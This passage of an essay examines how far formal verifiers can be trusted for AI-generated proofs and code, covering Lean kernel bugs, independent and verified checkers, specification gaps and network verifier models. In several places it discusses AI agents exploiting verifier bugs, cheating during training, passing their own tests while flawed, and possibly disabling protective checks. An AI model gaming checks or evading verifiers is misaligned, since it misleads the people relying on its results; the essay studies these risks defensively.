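In all of these cases, a person was looking for a bug or knew about it. Joachim Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, wrote in December in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

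Breitner's remark is some evidence, since he is well placed to hear about such cases. But he could not have known about an exploit that nobody noticed, or one that an AI company noticed during training and did not disclose. Max raises the second possibility about OpenAI's bugs, writing that it is unclear whether the company found all of them on purpose or whether some turned up when a model was cheating.

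Max has bet his co-author Thomas $256 that within a year somebody will publish an incorrect AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator. For Max to win, experienced Lean programmers who discuss the proof must also take at least 48 hours to find out that it is wrong. Both expect AI models to cheat, but Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, expects people to catch them.

His main reason is that a false proof has to look normal however it is checked. When he wrote out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reported an error before the definition reached the kernel, because another part of Lean made the check that the kernel had skipped. He is more worried about size, because a short exploit is easy to spot in a short file but harder to spot among the hundred million lines that AI models can now write around it.

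### Rechecking a proof with other tools

Building a Lean project runs its author's code, which can change how Lean reads the rest of the project. Comparator therefore builds the agent's project in isolation and exports the definitions, theorem statements and complete proofs to a file that contains no executable code. A kernel then reads that file in a separate process. This prevents attacks that need hostile code to run alongside the kernel, as Hulin's bug did.

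An exported proof can also go to checkers written by other people in other programming languages. To pass them all, a false proof has to exploit a mistake in each one. Kumar's false proof exploited mistakes in two checkers, but the checker nanoda caught all the further bugs that OpenAI's AI found. Lean's *Comparator* page describes nanoda as optional, but after the Collatz episode, Lean's developers made the online version of comparator run it by default.

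A second checker helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design, so running both would not have caught the bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that the extra checkers are worth using. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares exporting proofs to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it doesn't work either when the first car breaks down. De Moura published the results with nanoda two days later. They are a partial answer to Paulson, but they came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker helps in ordinary use.

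Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and one of these rules was the source of the Collatz bug. Two older proof assistants, Isabelle and HOL Light, construct such types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson compares constructing types this way to breaking rocks, and he admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Lean's developers have since started to simplify their kernel.

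### A checker with a proof of its own

Extra checkers make a false acceptance less likely. A proof that a checker is sound would rule out programming mistakes in it altogether.

At the end of July, Breitner first asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic based on set theory. Each accepted proof would have come with its own justification, similar to a certificate, so users would not have needed to trust the checker. The checker handled a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the bookkeeping made it too slow.

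The next attempt, a checker called con-leche, relies on a single proof that covers all inputs. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, every statement corresponds to a set, and every proof of it corresponds to a member of that set. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`, whatever the input file.

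This costs nothing in speed. Con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The proof still assumes that set theory contains no contradiction, and nobody can show that without assuming something at least as strong. Logicians already knew that Lean needs the standard axioms of set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets too large for the standard axioms to produce. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) sharpens this by showing that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in that set theory, which would satisfy most mathematicians.

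The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. A bug in that kernel would undermine the check only if the proof happened to rely on the bug, so the check is less circular than it looks. Since an AI wrote the proof, a suspicious user could also check it with other kernels.

Con-leche is also a Lean program, so a bug in Lean's compiler could make it misbehave even though the proof is right. Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs go through different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Since October, users have been able to run both with a single command, along with the other kernels that ship with Lean.

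### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

These tools had a serious test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At 17 million lines, it was too long for anyone to read.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published advice on what to make of such claims. OpenAI had just released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Some people thought the Lean code settled the matter, and others thought that Lean's soundness bugs made it nearly worthless. Buzzard's post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. The next day's joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers them for Alpöge's proof:

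| Buzzard's question | Main checks | What they excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it | A definition that the proof's author had chosen to make the task easier |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Missing or broken parts, or a result that depends on one person's computer |
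| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement | A proof of a different theorem with the same name |
| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels, two of them verified, checked the exported proof | Mistakes in the proof, and bugs in any single kernel |

It is unusually easy to check that Lean's Mathlib library states the Riemann hypothesis correctly. The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. Mathlib's version says that if the function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are excluded because they are long-known zeros. The number 1 is excluded because the function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A mathematician can compare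 this statement with a textbook in a minute. For many other theorems, as Buzzard notes, nobody has yet confirmed that the Lean statement is the right one.

Compiling the code can be difficult in practice. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores. He also kept the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

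*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files of the project compiled without errors. The compiled copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definition of the zeta function. The theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out `sorry` and any other unproved assumption. Nanoda accepted the 62-gigabyte exported proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64.

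The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined to check the proof because it used a kind of data type they did not support. These versions were incomplete, but they had done nothing unsound. A newer version of con-leche that supported the data type accepted the proof. When Sutherland last updated the page, on the evening of the release, Lean's own kernel had rechecked the compiled files one by one but was still checking the exported proof. According to the joint statement, the kernel and con-ron also accepted the exported proof.

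Sutherland used Claude Code, an AI from Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, to run these checks. Readers don't have to take Sutherland's word for the results, though. The page provides the exported proof, a fingerprint of each file and the commands to run, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks.

After these checks, the Riemann hypothesis could be false only if set theory contains a contradiction or a single proof exploits a different mistake in each of several programs. The Lean community established this in about a day, and nobody had to understand the proof. This is the strongest example so far of a check that doesn't require trusting the author.

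### Philipp's system for program verification

Software verification rarely gets this much scrutiny. When Verus checks a program, for example, usually no second solver checks Z3's answer. Philipp built a system to give such answers some of the same protection. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the frozen specifications.

Each kind of certificate has two checkers. Agents write the first in Isabelle, with a proof that it is sound. Other agents write a faster one in Rust and verify it with Verus. The two checkers depend on different proof tools and compilers, and the system counts a Verus query as certified only if both accept its certificate. The exception is queries about individual bits, which have only one chain of checks.

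Verus itself relies on Z3, the program that Philipp wanted to stop trusting, so he had the system check every answer Z3 gave while Verus was verifying the Rust checkers. The system certified all 3,726 queries from this run and from 17 small example programs. On a laptop, this took about as long as Verus's own run. The examples were Philipp's, so the result does not show how much of other people's code the system could handle.

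The system also checks the last step of the translation from a program into queries by recomputing each query and comparing it with the text that Z3 received. Four of six independent reviews of this part found serious faults, although the agents' own tests had all passed each time. In the fourth, the reviewer found that two parts of the system read the same text differently, and used this to get a false result certified.

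Testing the verified checkers against existing tools turned up bugs in three other proof checkers and five solvers. One widely used checker accepted a "proof" that these two clauses cannot both be true:

1. x or y
2. not x or y

Setting y to true satisfies both. A solver called Sundance had a subtler fault. It ignored some of the commands in its input and produced a correct proof about the remaining problem. A checker that examined only the proof would have accepted it, so a checker must also read the original problem itself. Philipp reported the bugs that were still open, and the developers of Z3 and of another solver, clasp, fixed most of theirs within three days.

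Philipp then tested the system's defences by planting defects. The verified checkers and the translation check stopped all 44 defects they were tested on, but the ordinary software around them missed 14 of 17. This software protects the specifications, looks for commands that bypass proof, confirms that the tests are real and prints the verdict. It let through all seven fake tests, including one that compared a file with itself. In another case the checker correctly rejected a proof, but the altered code that printed the result could report it as verified.

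Philipp repaired the gaps, and the same defects no longer get through. He points out that this is little evidence that the next variant would be caught. The protective tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them. Nearly all the agents used the same AI model, so an agent reviewing another's work may have the same blind spots.

The trust manifests include the first part of Verus's translation, which the system does not check. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus he used, and each lets a false claim about an ordinary program pass. Verus sends Z3 the wrong query, Z3 answers it correctly, and the system certifies the answer. Philipp's own checkers avoid this problem because every result must also pass a checker that does not depend on Verus. Someone who used the system to verify another program would not have that second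 check.

### Validators that nobody double-checked

Many tools that check changes before they reach a live system have neither a soundness proof nor a second tool to compare results with.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. According to Meta's engineers, a command meant to measure spare capacity on the network linking the company's data centres disconnected the whole network during routine maintenance. Meta had an audit tool to stop commands like this, but a bug in the tool let this one through. The company's name servers, which tell the rest of the internet how to find Facebook, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes that other networks used to reach them. The failure also broke many of the tools engineers would normally have used to fix it.

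CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 is more instructive because the company published a detailed analysis. CrowdStrike makes security software for businesses and regularly sends it new rules for detecting attacks. On 19 July, one such update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The template for these rules had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the software never looked for the missing value. One of the new rules did check that field, so the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

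CrowdStrike's content validator had passed the rule because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. In its first report, the company called this a bug in the validator and said it had released the update partly because it trusted the validator's checks. The failure was partly an evaluation gap and partly a model gap, since the rule would have been harmless on software that supplied 21 values. A second validator might not have helped if it had been built from the same template, but loading the new rule on one ordinary Windows computer would have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike has since made the software check the length of the list, and it now releases such updates in stages.

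### Where the evaluation gap remains

For a Lean theorem, the evaluation gap is now very small if someone exports the proof and runs it through several kernels, including a verified one. The gap is also very small for simple "unsatisfiable" answers with certificates if a verified checker checks them.

Certificates guard against solver bugs in program verifiers such as Verus, but the translation from program to query still has known bugs. Rocq has a small kernel but also a recent record of soundness bugs, so the proofs about the 123 libraries would be more convincing if an independent checker had also accepted them. Batfish and ordinary type checkers are large programs, and usually no other tool checks their results. A company's home-made validator may have had less testing than either. When an agent's change passes one of these tools, a bug in the tool could realistically be the reason.

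Even Lean users get the full protection only if they ask for it, and external checkers cannot yet handle the largest projects. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The largest AI-written proofs may therefore get the least checking for now.

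## How much specifications leave unsaid

Even with a flawless verifier, a pass covers only the properties somebody wrote down. For example, the theorem about lean-zip, the compression library that an AI converted into Lean, is short and impressive but leaves out a surprising amount.

### The lean-zip theorem

De Moura gave the first version of the theorem in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. For any data smaller than a gigabyte, and any compression level:

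decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The gigabyte limit was there only because it made the AI's proof easier. By June, Lean's developers were showing a version that let the caller set the limit, and they told their audience that the AI had "proved the code correct".

Two functions that only copy their input would satisfy this theorem. It would also hold if "compress" wrote every byte twice and "decompress" kept every second byte, even though every file would double in size.

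Lean-zip really does compress data, and the AI also proved theorems about several of its components. But the round-trip theorem alone would still hold if:

- compressed files were bigger than the originals
- they used a private format that no other program could read
- the decompressor rejected every file that another program had compressed
- a damaged or hostile file made the decompressor return nonsense or use up the computer's memory
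- compressing a one-page letter took a week.

The third and fourth are possible because the theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor wrote. The zlib format allows many ways to compress the same data, and other programs may use different ones. An attacker can also write a file by hand, probably one that no compressor would produce.

### Two bugs that the proofs did not cover

In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a Claude agent's weekend-long attack on lean-zip. The author first removed all the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 hostile files based on known weaknesses in zlib. After nearly 106 million runs, it had found two bugs.

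ZIP archives bundle compressed files together, and an archive's header gives the size of each compressed file. Lean-zip's archive reader used this number without comparing it with the size of the archive. The header of a 156-byte archive could therefore give a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip would run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first. Lean-zip's proofs did not cover the archive reader, so this was a requirement gap.

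The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It keeps the sum as a 64-bit number, which goes back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If an archive's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited number into them, which overwrites whatever is next in memory. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug at the time. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, so no theorem about lean-zip's own code could have exposed the bug.

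A round-trip theorem for archives would not have helped with either bug, because an archive that lean-zip wrote itself would contain the true sizes. A better theorem would be that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the archive has left. Proving it would have required fixing the first bug and would have stopped lean-zip from triggering the second, although other Lean programs could still have triggered it.

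Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is the more remarkable result according to kirancodes.me. Lean as a programming language is probably partly responsible, because the archive reader had no memory errors either, and nobody had proved anything about it.

The post compares lean-zip with CompCert, a C compiler that is mostly verified. When researchers tested CompCert with randomly generated programs in 2011, they found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps. Lean-zip's proofs held up equally well where they applied. If the runtime and compiler work correctly, anyone can compress any data within the size limit and get it back. The proofs did not cover the archive reader, even though it was part of the same library.

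### A theorem that covers more

A partial specification can be much more informative than lean-zip's round trip. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Part of the decompressor steps through a table of numbered rows. Each row gives a symbol to output and a range of possible next rows, and the next few bits of the file select one from that range.

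In the post's example, the table has 16 rows, numbered 0 to 15, and five of them output the symbol B. These five lead to rows 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, so together they cover the whole table exactly once. AI models proved that any table the program builds has four properties:

1. It has the right number of rows.
2. Each symbol has the number of rows that its frequency calls for.
3. Every row leads only to rows that exist.
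4. For each symbol in use, exactly one of its rows leads to any given row.

The third property means the decompressor can never look for a row outside the table. The proof took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the monthly allowance on a $20 subscription, though the models had to rewrite some of the code to make proofs easier.

Even these four properties do not determine the table. Row 0 in the example outputs A and row 3 outputs D. If the program swapped the contents of those two rows, all four properties would still hold, but the decompressor would produce D where the standard requires A. The theorem also applies only if the program returns a table, so a program that never returned one would satisfy it.

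ImperialViolet also tested the program on three sample tables from the Zstandard standard. These tests were a useful addition to the theorem about every possible input because they would catch a program that always gave up, and probably one that put rows in the wrong order.

### Lean statements that differ from the paper's theorem

Mathematicians have the same problem when they state a theorem in Lean. In the post that sets out his four questions, Buzzard gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem on Xena:

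```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts as well-formed the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. The statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the author would soon wonder why. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone fixed the problem with zero but also added the assumption that n is a multiple of 4. The statement would be true and much easier to prove, since Fermat proved that case. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

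OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers included Lean code for 290 theorems. According to Buzzard, the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive in its own right. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the translations into Lean were finished. But a reader who sees Lean code alongside a paper could easily assume that Lean has checked the paper's main result.

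Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite groups, including 26 "sporadic" ones that belong to no infinite family. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, and someone checking the statement would have to read about 5,600 of them to see how the groups are defined. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

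He says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof does rule out some errors. If one definition described the wrong sporadic group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But the proof would not reveal a definition that was too broad. For example, if one of the infinite families accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true.

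A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond what is already in Mathlib. Most people may be unable to review a statement that long, which weakens the argument that they can read the specification and let the kernel check the proof.

### The Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI solved

A specification can also be clear, public and expertly written, and still differ from what most people in the field want. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. The official statement of the problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, gives four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show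 that it can blow up.

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, along with a Lean version. The proof applies a smooth external force to the fluid, which C and D allow, but most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no external force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) reports that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a contrived force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre accepts that OpenAI settled the official problem but told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach of building a special force, replies that every known fluid is under some external force.

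OpenAI gave the four versions to separate groups of agents, so some agents were explicitly working on versions that allow a force. They answered the question they were given, although Howlett writes that the AI in a sense exploited a loophole. The loophole was in the official statement, and it went largely unnoticed for 26 years because nobody had a proof that used it. If this can happen even with a million-dollar prize question, it can happen with a specification that a company writes for its billing software.

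### Whether Lean checked the proof in the paper

OpenAI's written proof and its Lean proof are separate documents. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the two and found that they use different arguments.

The researchers first show how this can happen with a small example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for the same argument in Lean. GPT-6 Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Lean correctly accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

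Something similar can happen whenever the goal is a Lean proof that compiles. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. If a written step is wrong or hard to translate, the AI can replace it with another.

Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof in detail. The first is in a bound on the solution of an auxiliary equation and its first m derivatives. The paper's bound uses the first m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code's uses m + 5. Both arguments sum an infinite series over a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink with the third power of the distance from the centre in the paper and roughly the fourth power in the Lean code, so the code needs one more derivative.

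The second mismatch is in an estimate that helps show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how much the solutions differ, while the Lean bound also depends on a second, because the AI proved it with different inequalities.

Despite the two mismatches, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem to be true, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that Lean did not check the written proof, which matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate results. Anyone who uses the bound with m + 4 derivatives is relying on the paper's argument alone, because Lean checked only the weaker bound.

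OpenAI described its code as a formalisation of "the results presented in" the paper, which could mean only the main theorems or all the intermediate results too. No one, including OpenAI, appears to have published a reply to the criticism.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate all mathematical writing faithfully, a result that doesn't depend on what they found in OpenAI's proof. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is right for every number r, but N might not exist. If the equation is x + y = n, for example, x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so neither N nor r exists.

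Lean can accept a translation of this passage anyway. Its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation would therefore use N = 0 and r = 1, and the theorem about r would pass even though the textbook's r does not exist.

A perfect translator would have to translate such a passage if N exists and refuse if it doesn't. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether N exists if the equations may have nine or more unknowns. This is true even for a program that could tell whether any other program will ever stop.

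The result rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong. It does not show how often AI models mistranslate ordinary mathematics, where authors seldom define numbers like this. A translator could write "if N exists" into the Lean theorem and leave the question open, though Bastounis and colleagues would probably say this changes the meaning. Neither this result nor the Navier–Stokes mismatches give any reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked, as long as someone has confirmed that the Lean statement is the intended one.

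Mistranslated statements are a bigger practical problem than mismatched proofs. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at individual books. One examined a book in which Meta reported 56% of the target statements as done, and concluded that none were accurate. Another found that, in an algebraic geometry book, the AI had proved only the results that were already in Mathlib. These comments do not give an error rate for all 26 books, but Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check the meaning of the translations, and those models missed errors that experts found quickly.

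### How much of a network's configuration the tests cover

In *Test Coverage for Network Configurations*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a network's configuration a set of checks leaves out. Their tool, NetCov, reports which lines of the configuration files a test suite covers. A line counts as covered if a test examines it directly or if it helped produce a route that a test examined, even if the route is on a different router.

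They applied NetCov to Internet2, a network that connects American universities and other research institutions. It had ten main routers, and NetCov could analyse about 65,000 lines of their configuration. The test suite had three tests:

- Routes with a certain label must not leave the network.
- Routers must reject outside routes to private addresses.
- If several neighbours offer a route to the same place, the router must choose the preferred type of neighbour.

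Together, the tests covered 26.1% of the lines. Another 27.9% were dead code, such as policies that no connection referred to. Even excluding dead code, the tests missed nearly two thirds of the lines.

Most outside connections used a policy with five clauses, each of which rejected a different kind of bad route. The second test covered only the clause about private addresses. If an AI agent had deleted the clause that stops outsiders from announcing routes to Internet2's own addresses, the change would probably have passed all three tests. Xu and colleagues raised coverage to 43% by adding a test for the other four clauses and two tests for other parts of the configuration.

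More thorough testing of the live routes would still have missed much of the configuration. Xu and colleagues calculated that testing every forwarding rule on every router would cover only 41% of it. Many of the remaining lines take effect only when a link fails or a neighbour announces an unusual route.

The result was very different for a simulated data centre with 80 routers, where three tests covered 85.3% of the lines. Each test covered more than 80% on its own, and they mostly covered the same lines. The routers in a data centre have similar configurations and jobs, so a few general requirements cover most of the lines.

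Coverage figures can make a specification look better than it is, because a test may use a line without checking that the line does what the engineers want. The Internet2 figure could also greatly understate how much Internet2's own engineers were checking, because the three tests came from an earlier research paper. There seems to be no public figure for how much of a real network its operators' own tests cover.

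### Correct answers that reveal a secret

Sometimes no requirement about a program's answers would be enough. De Moura's example of the encryption library, whose running time varies with the secret key, is one of these cases. Many encryption methods raise a number a to a secret power and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Leaving out the remainder step, a standard way to compute the power is:

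```
result = 1
for each binary digit of the key, from left to right:
    result = result * result
    if the digit is 1:
        result = result * a
```

If the key is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the result goes from 1 to a, then a³, a⁶ and a¹³. This takes seven multiplications: one for each of the four digits and one more for each of the three 1s. If the key is 8, or 1000 in binary, it takes only five.

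An attacker who can measure the difference learns how many 1s the key has. Only four of the 16 possible four-digit keys have three 1s, so an attacker who measures a time equal to seven multiplications rules out the other twelve. Real keys are much longer, but precise measurements can sometimes reveal individual steps and therefore individual digits.

One remedy is to do the second multiplication every time, and keep or discard the result without using an `if`. The new program returns the same answers as the old one, so a specification that covers only the answers, however detailed, must accept both programs or reject both.

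The specification in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* instead requires that no branch in the program depends on the key and that the program's pattern of memory accesses reveals nothing about the key. To check this, a verifier has to compare what the program does with different keys. It also needs a description of the program that includes its branches and memory accesses, which a purely mathematical definition of the function leaves out. De Moura therefore wants Lean to support specialised languages for reasoning about these details.

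A proof that the first program computes the right power is still valid. The program returns the correct answer for every key, even while an attacker uses its running time to work out the key.

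## Whether the checked model matches the running system

Even if a specification exactly matches what people want and the verifier has no bugs, a pass can be misleading, because the verifier works from a description of the system, and that description may be wrong. The best evidence on this comes from computer networks, where some operators regularly compare their verifier's predictions with what the routers do.

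### Routers that interpret the same command differently

Alibaba links its data centres with a private network, which in 2020 had hundreds of routers from several manufacturers. The company checks changes with Hoyan, a verifier that simulates how routers exchange routes, much as Batfish does. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* that Hoyan's early predictions were often wrong because manufacturers implement the same protocols differently and typically don't share the details.

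One example involves BGP, the protocol networks use to share routes. Each network has a number, and a BGP route lists the numbers of the networks along the way. Some numbers are private, and routers have a command that removes them before passing a route on. One manufacturer's command removes every private number, but another's stops at the first public one. If the list is 65001, 200, 65002, and only 200 is public, the first router passes on "200" and the second passes on "200, 65002". Routers often choose the route with the shorter list, so this difference can change where traffic goes.

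Manufacturers also differ in how their routers handle packets that match no rule in an access list. The formula for the branch office's list started as "false" because most routers drop such packets. For a router that lets them through, it would have to start as "true", which could change the verdict. This difference potentially affected 87.5% of Alibaba's devices.

Ye and colleagues measured Hoyan's accuracy by comparing its results for each block of addresses with the routers' actual routing tables. At first, accuracy was 50% or lower for half of the blocks. Six months later, after the engineers had corrected the models, it was 100% for 95% of the blocks. Finding out what to correct was harder than writing the corrections, which took between 13 and 66 lines of code for each of the eight main differences.

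A simplified real case with four routers in a row, R1 to R4, shows how a verifier's model can differ from the running network. R1 labeled its routes to two blocks of addresses, and R4 accepted only routes with that label. In Hoyan's model, R2 passed the labels on, but routers from R2's manufacturer remove them by default. R3 put the label back on only one of the two routes, so R4 accepted just that one, although Hoyan had predicted it would accept both.

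An engineer who noticed the missing route would probably start with R3 or R4, which were working as expected. Hoyan instead compares every attribute of a route, including labels, at each router to find the first place where the prediction and reality differ. This comparison would not have exposed the error through the other route, because R3 restored that route's label and all the tables matched. Hoyan's prediction for that route was right by luck and would have become wrong as soon as someone removed R3's rule. To catch such cases, Hoyan also examines the messages between routers.

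### Why predictions still go wrong

By the end of 2024 the network had more than 2,000 routers. Hoyan now simulates it every day and compares the results with monitoring data and, for important routes, with the live routers. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *New Evolution of Hoyan*, list the problems that these comparisons uncovered between September 2022 and March 2023:

| Cause | Share of problems |
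|---|---|
| Wrong or missing monitoring data about routes, connections or traffic | 53.9% |
| Mistakes in reading configurations or preparing other inputs | 19.2% |
| Bugs in the simulation | 7.7% |
| Manufacturers' differences that the model lacked | 5.8% |
| Features that Hoyan did not support | 3.9% |
| Routes that can settle in more than one way | 1.9% |
| Unknown | 7.7% |

More than half of the problems came from bad information about the network's current state, such as an outdated list of connections, so a good model of each router is not enough. These figures count problems, not the share of Hoyan's predictions that were wrong.

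Yuan and colleagues also kept finding differences between manufacturers' routers, and they report 16 new ones. In one case, a link carried much more traffic than Hoyan had predicted. Hoyan's model split the traffic between two routes of equal cost, but the real router sent everything along one of them. The engineers eventually had to ask the manufacturer, which explained that its routers treat the cost of certain tunnelled routes as zero, whereas other manufacturers' routers do not.

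The share of incidents on the network caused by misconfigurations has fallen from 56% to 5%, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Hoyan.

Brown and colleagues, who developed Batfish, had a similar experience, although they do not report how often its predictions were wrong. Most errors came from behaviour that router manufacturers had not documented. For example, a configuration may tell a router to filter incoming routes with a filter that nobody has defined. The router might accept every route or none, and the manual may not say which. Changes in behaviour between software versions, which people usually worry about, rarely caused problems.

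To find such errors, the developers built small test networks with real router software and included configurations that deliberately departed from the recommended ones. They compared the results with Batfish's and repeated the comparisons daily as Batfish changed. They also compared Batfish's two methods of tracing packets, one that follows whole sets of packets and one that follows a single packet. This revealed several bugs, but it could not reveal errors in the forwarding tables, because both methods used the same tables.

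Brown and colleagues point out that an imperfect model can still find serious mistakes. This makes Batfish useful to an engineer looking for errors. A pass is less reassuring when it is the main reason for accepting an agent's change, because the change may be wrong exactly where Batfish's network model is wrong.

Another option is to stop writing models by hand. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, which draws on interviews with network engineers, attributes the limited use of network verifiers to handwritten models and proposes running the manufacturers' own software in an emulated network instead. An emulated R2 would have stripped the labels even if no one knew that the real one did. Alibaba's engineers had considered emulation but could not get suitable software for every router, and one estimate put the cost at $100 an hour for a single data centre. Manufacturers now offer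 more of their software in a suitable form. But an emulated network with a wrong list of connections would still give wrong answers, as Hoyan did.

### Timing and unfinished changes

Even an accurate model may describe only one of the states a network can reach. In another case from Alibaba, router A was offered a route by its outside neighbour C, and router B was offered a route to the same addresses by its outside neighbour D. The operators wanted both routers to use C, so they planned to have A raise the priority of C's route when passing it to B.

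If C's route reached B before D's route reached A, B would choose C's route and both routers would use C. But if D's route reached A first, A would prefer it and never pass C's route on, so B would never receive the higher-priority route and both routers would use D.

Hoyan can detect when routers could settle on more than one outcome by writing their choices as logical formulas and checking whether the formulas have more than one solution. Batfish controls the order in which its simulated routers exchange messages, so that engineers get the same answer every time. A passing check may therefore cover only one of the possible outcomes.

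Unfinished changes also cause problems. Alibaba's operators wanted to move some traffic from router A in the old network to router B in the new one. They had prepared two other routers, M1 and M2, with a rule that rejected all of B's routes, followed by a rule that accepted the one they needed. The final step, deleting the first rule, would have worked on M2, but M1 had never received the second rule. M1 would have kept sending its traffic to A, which would have forwarded it through M2 to B and overloaded the link between A and M2.

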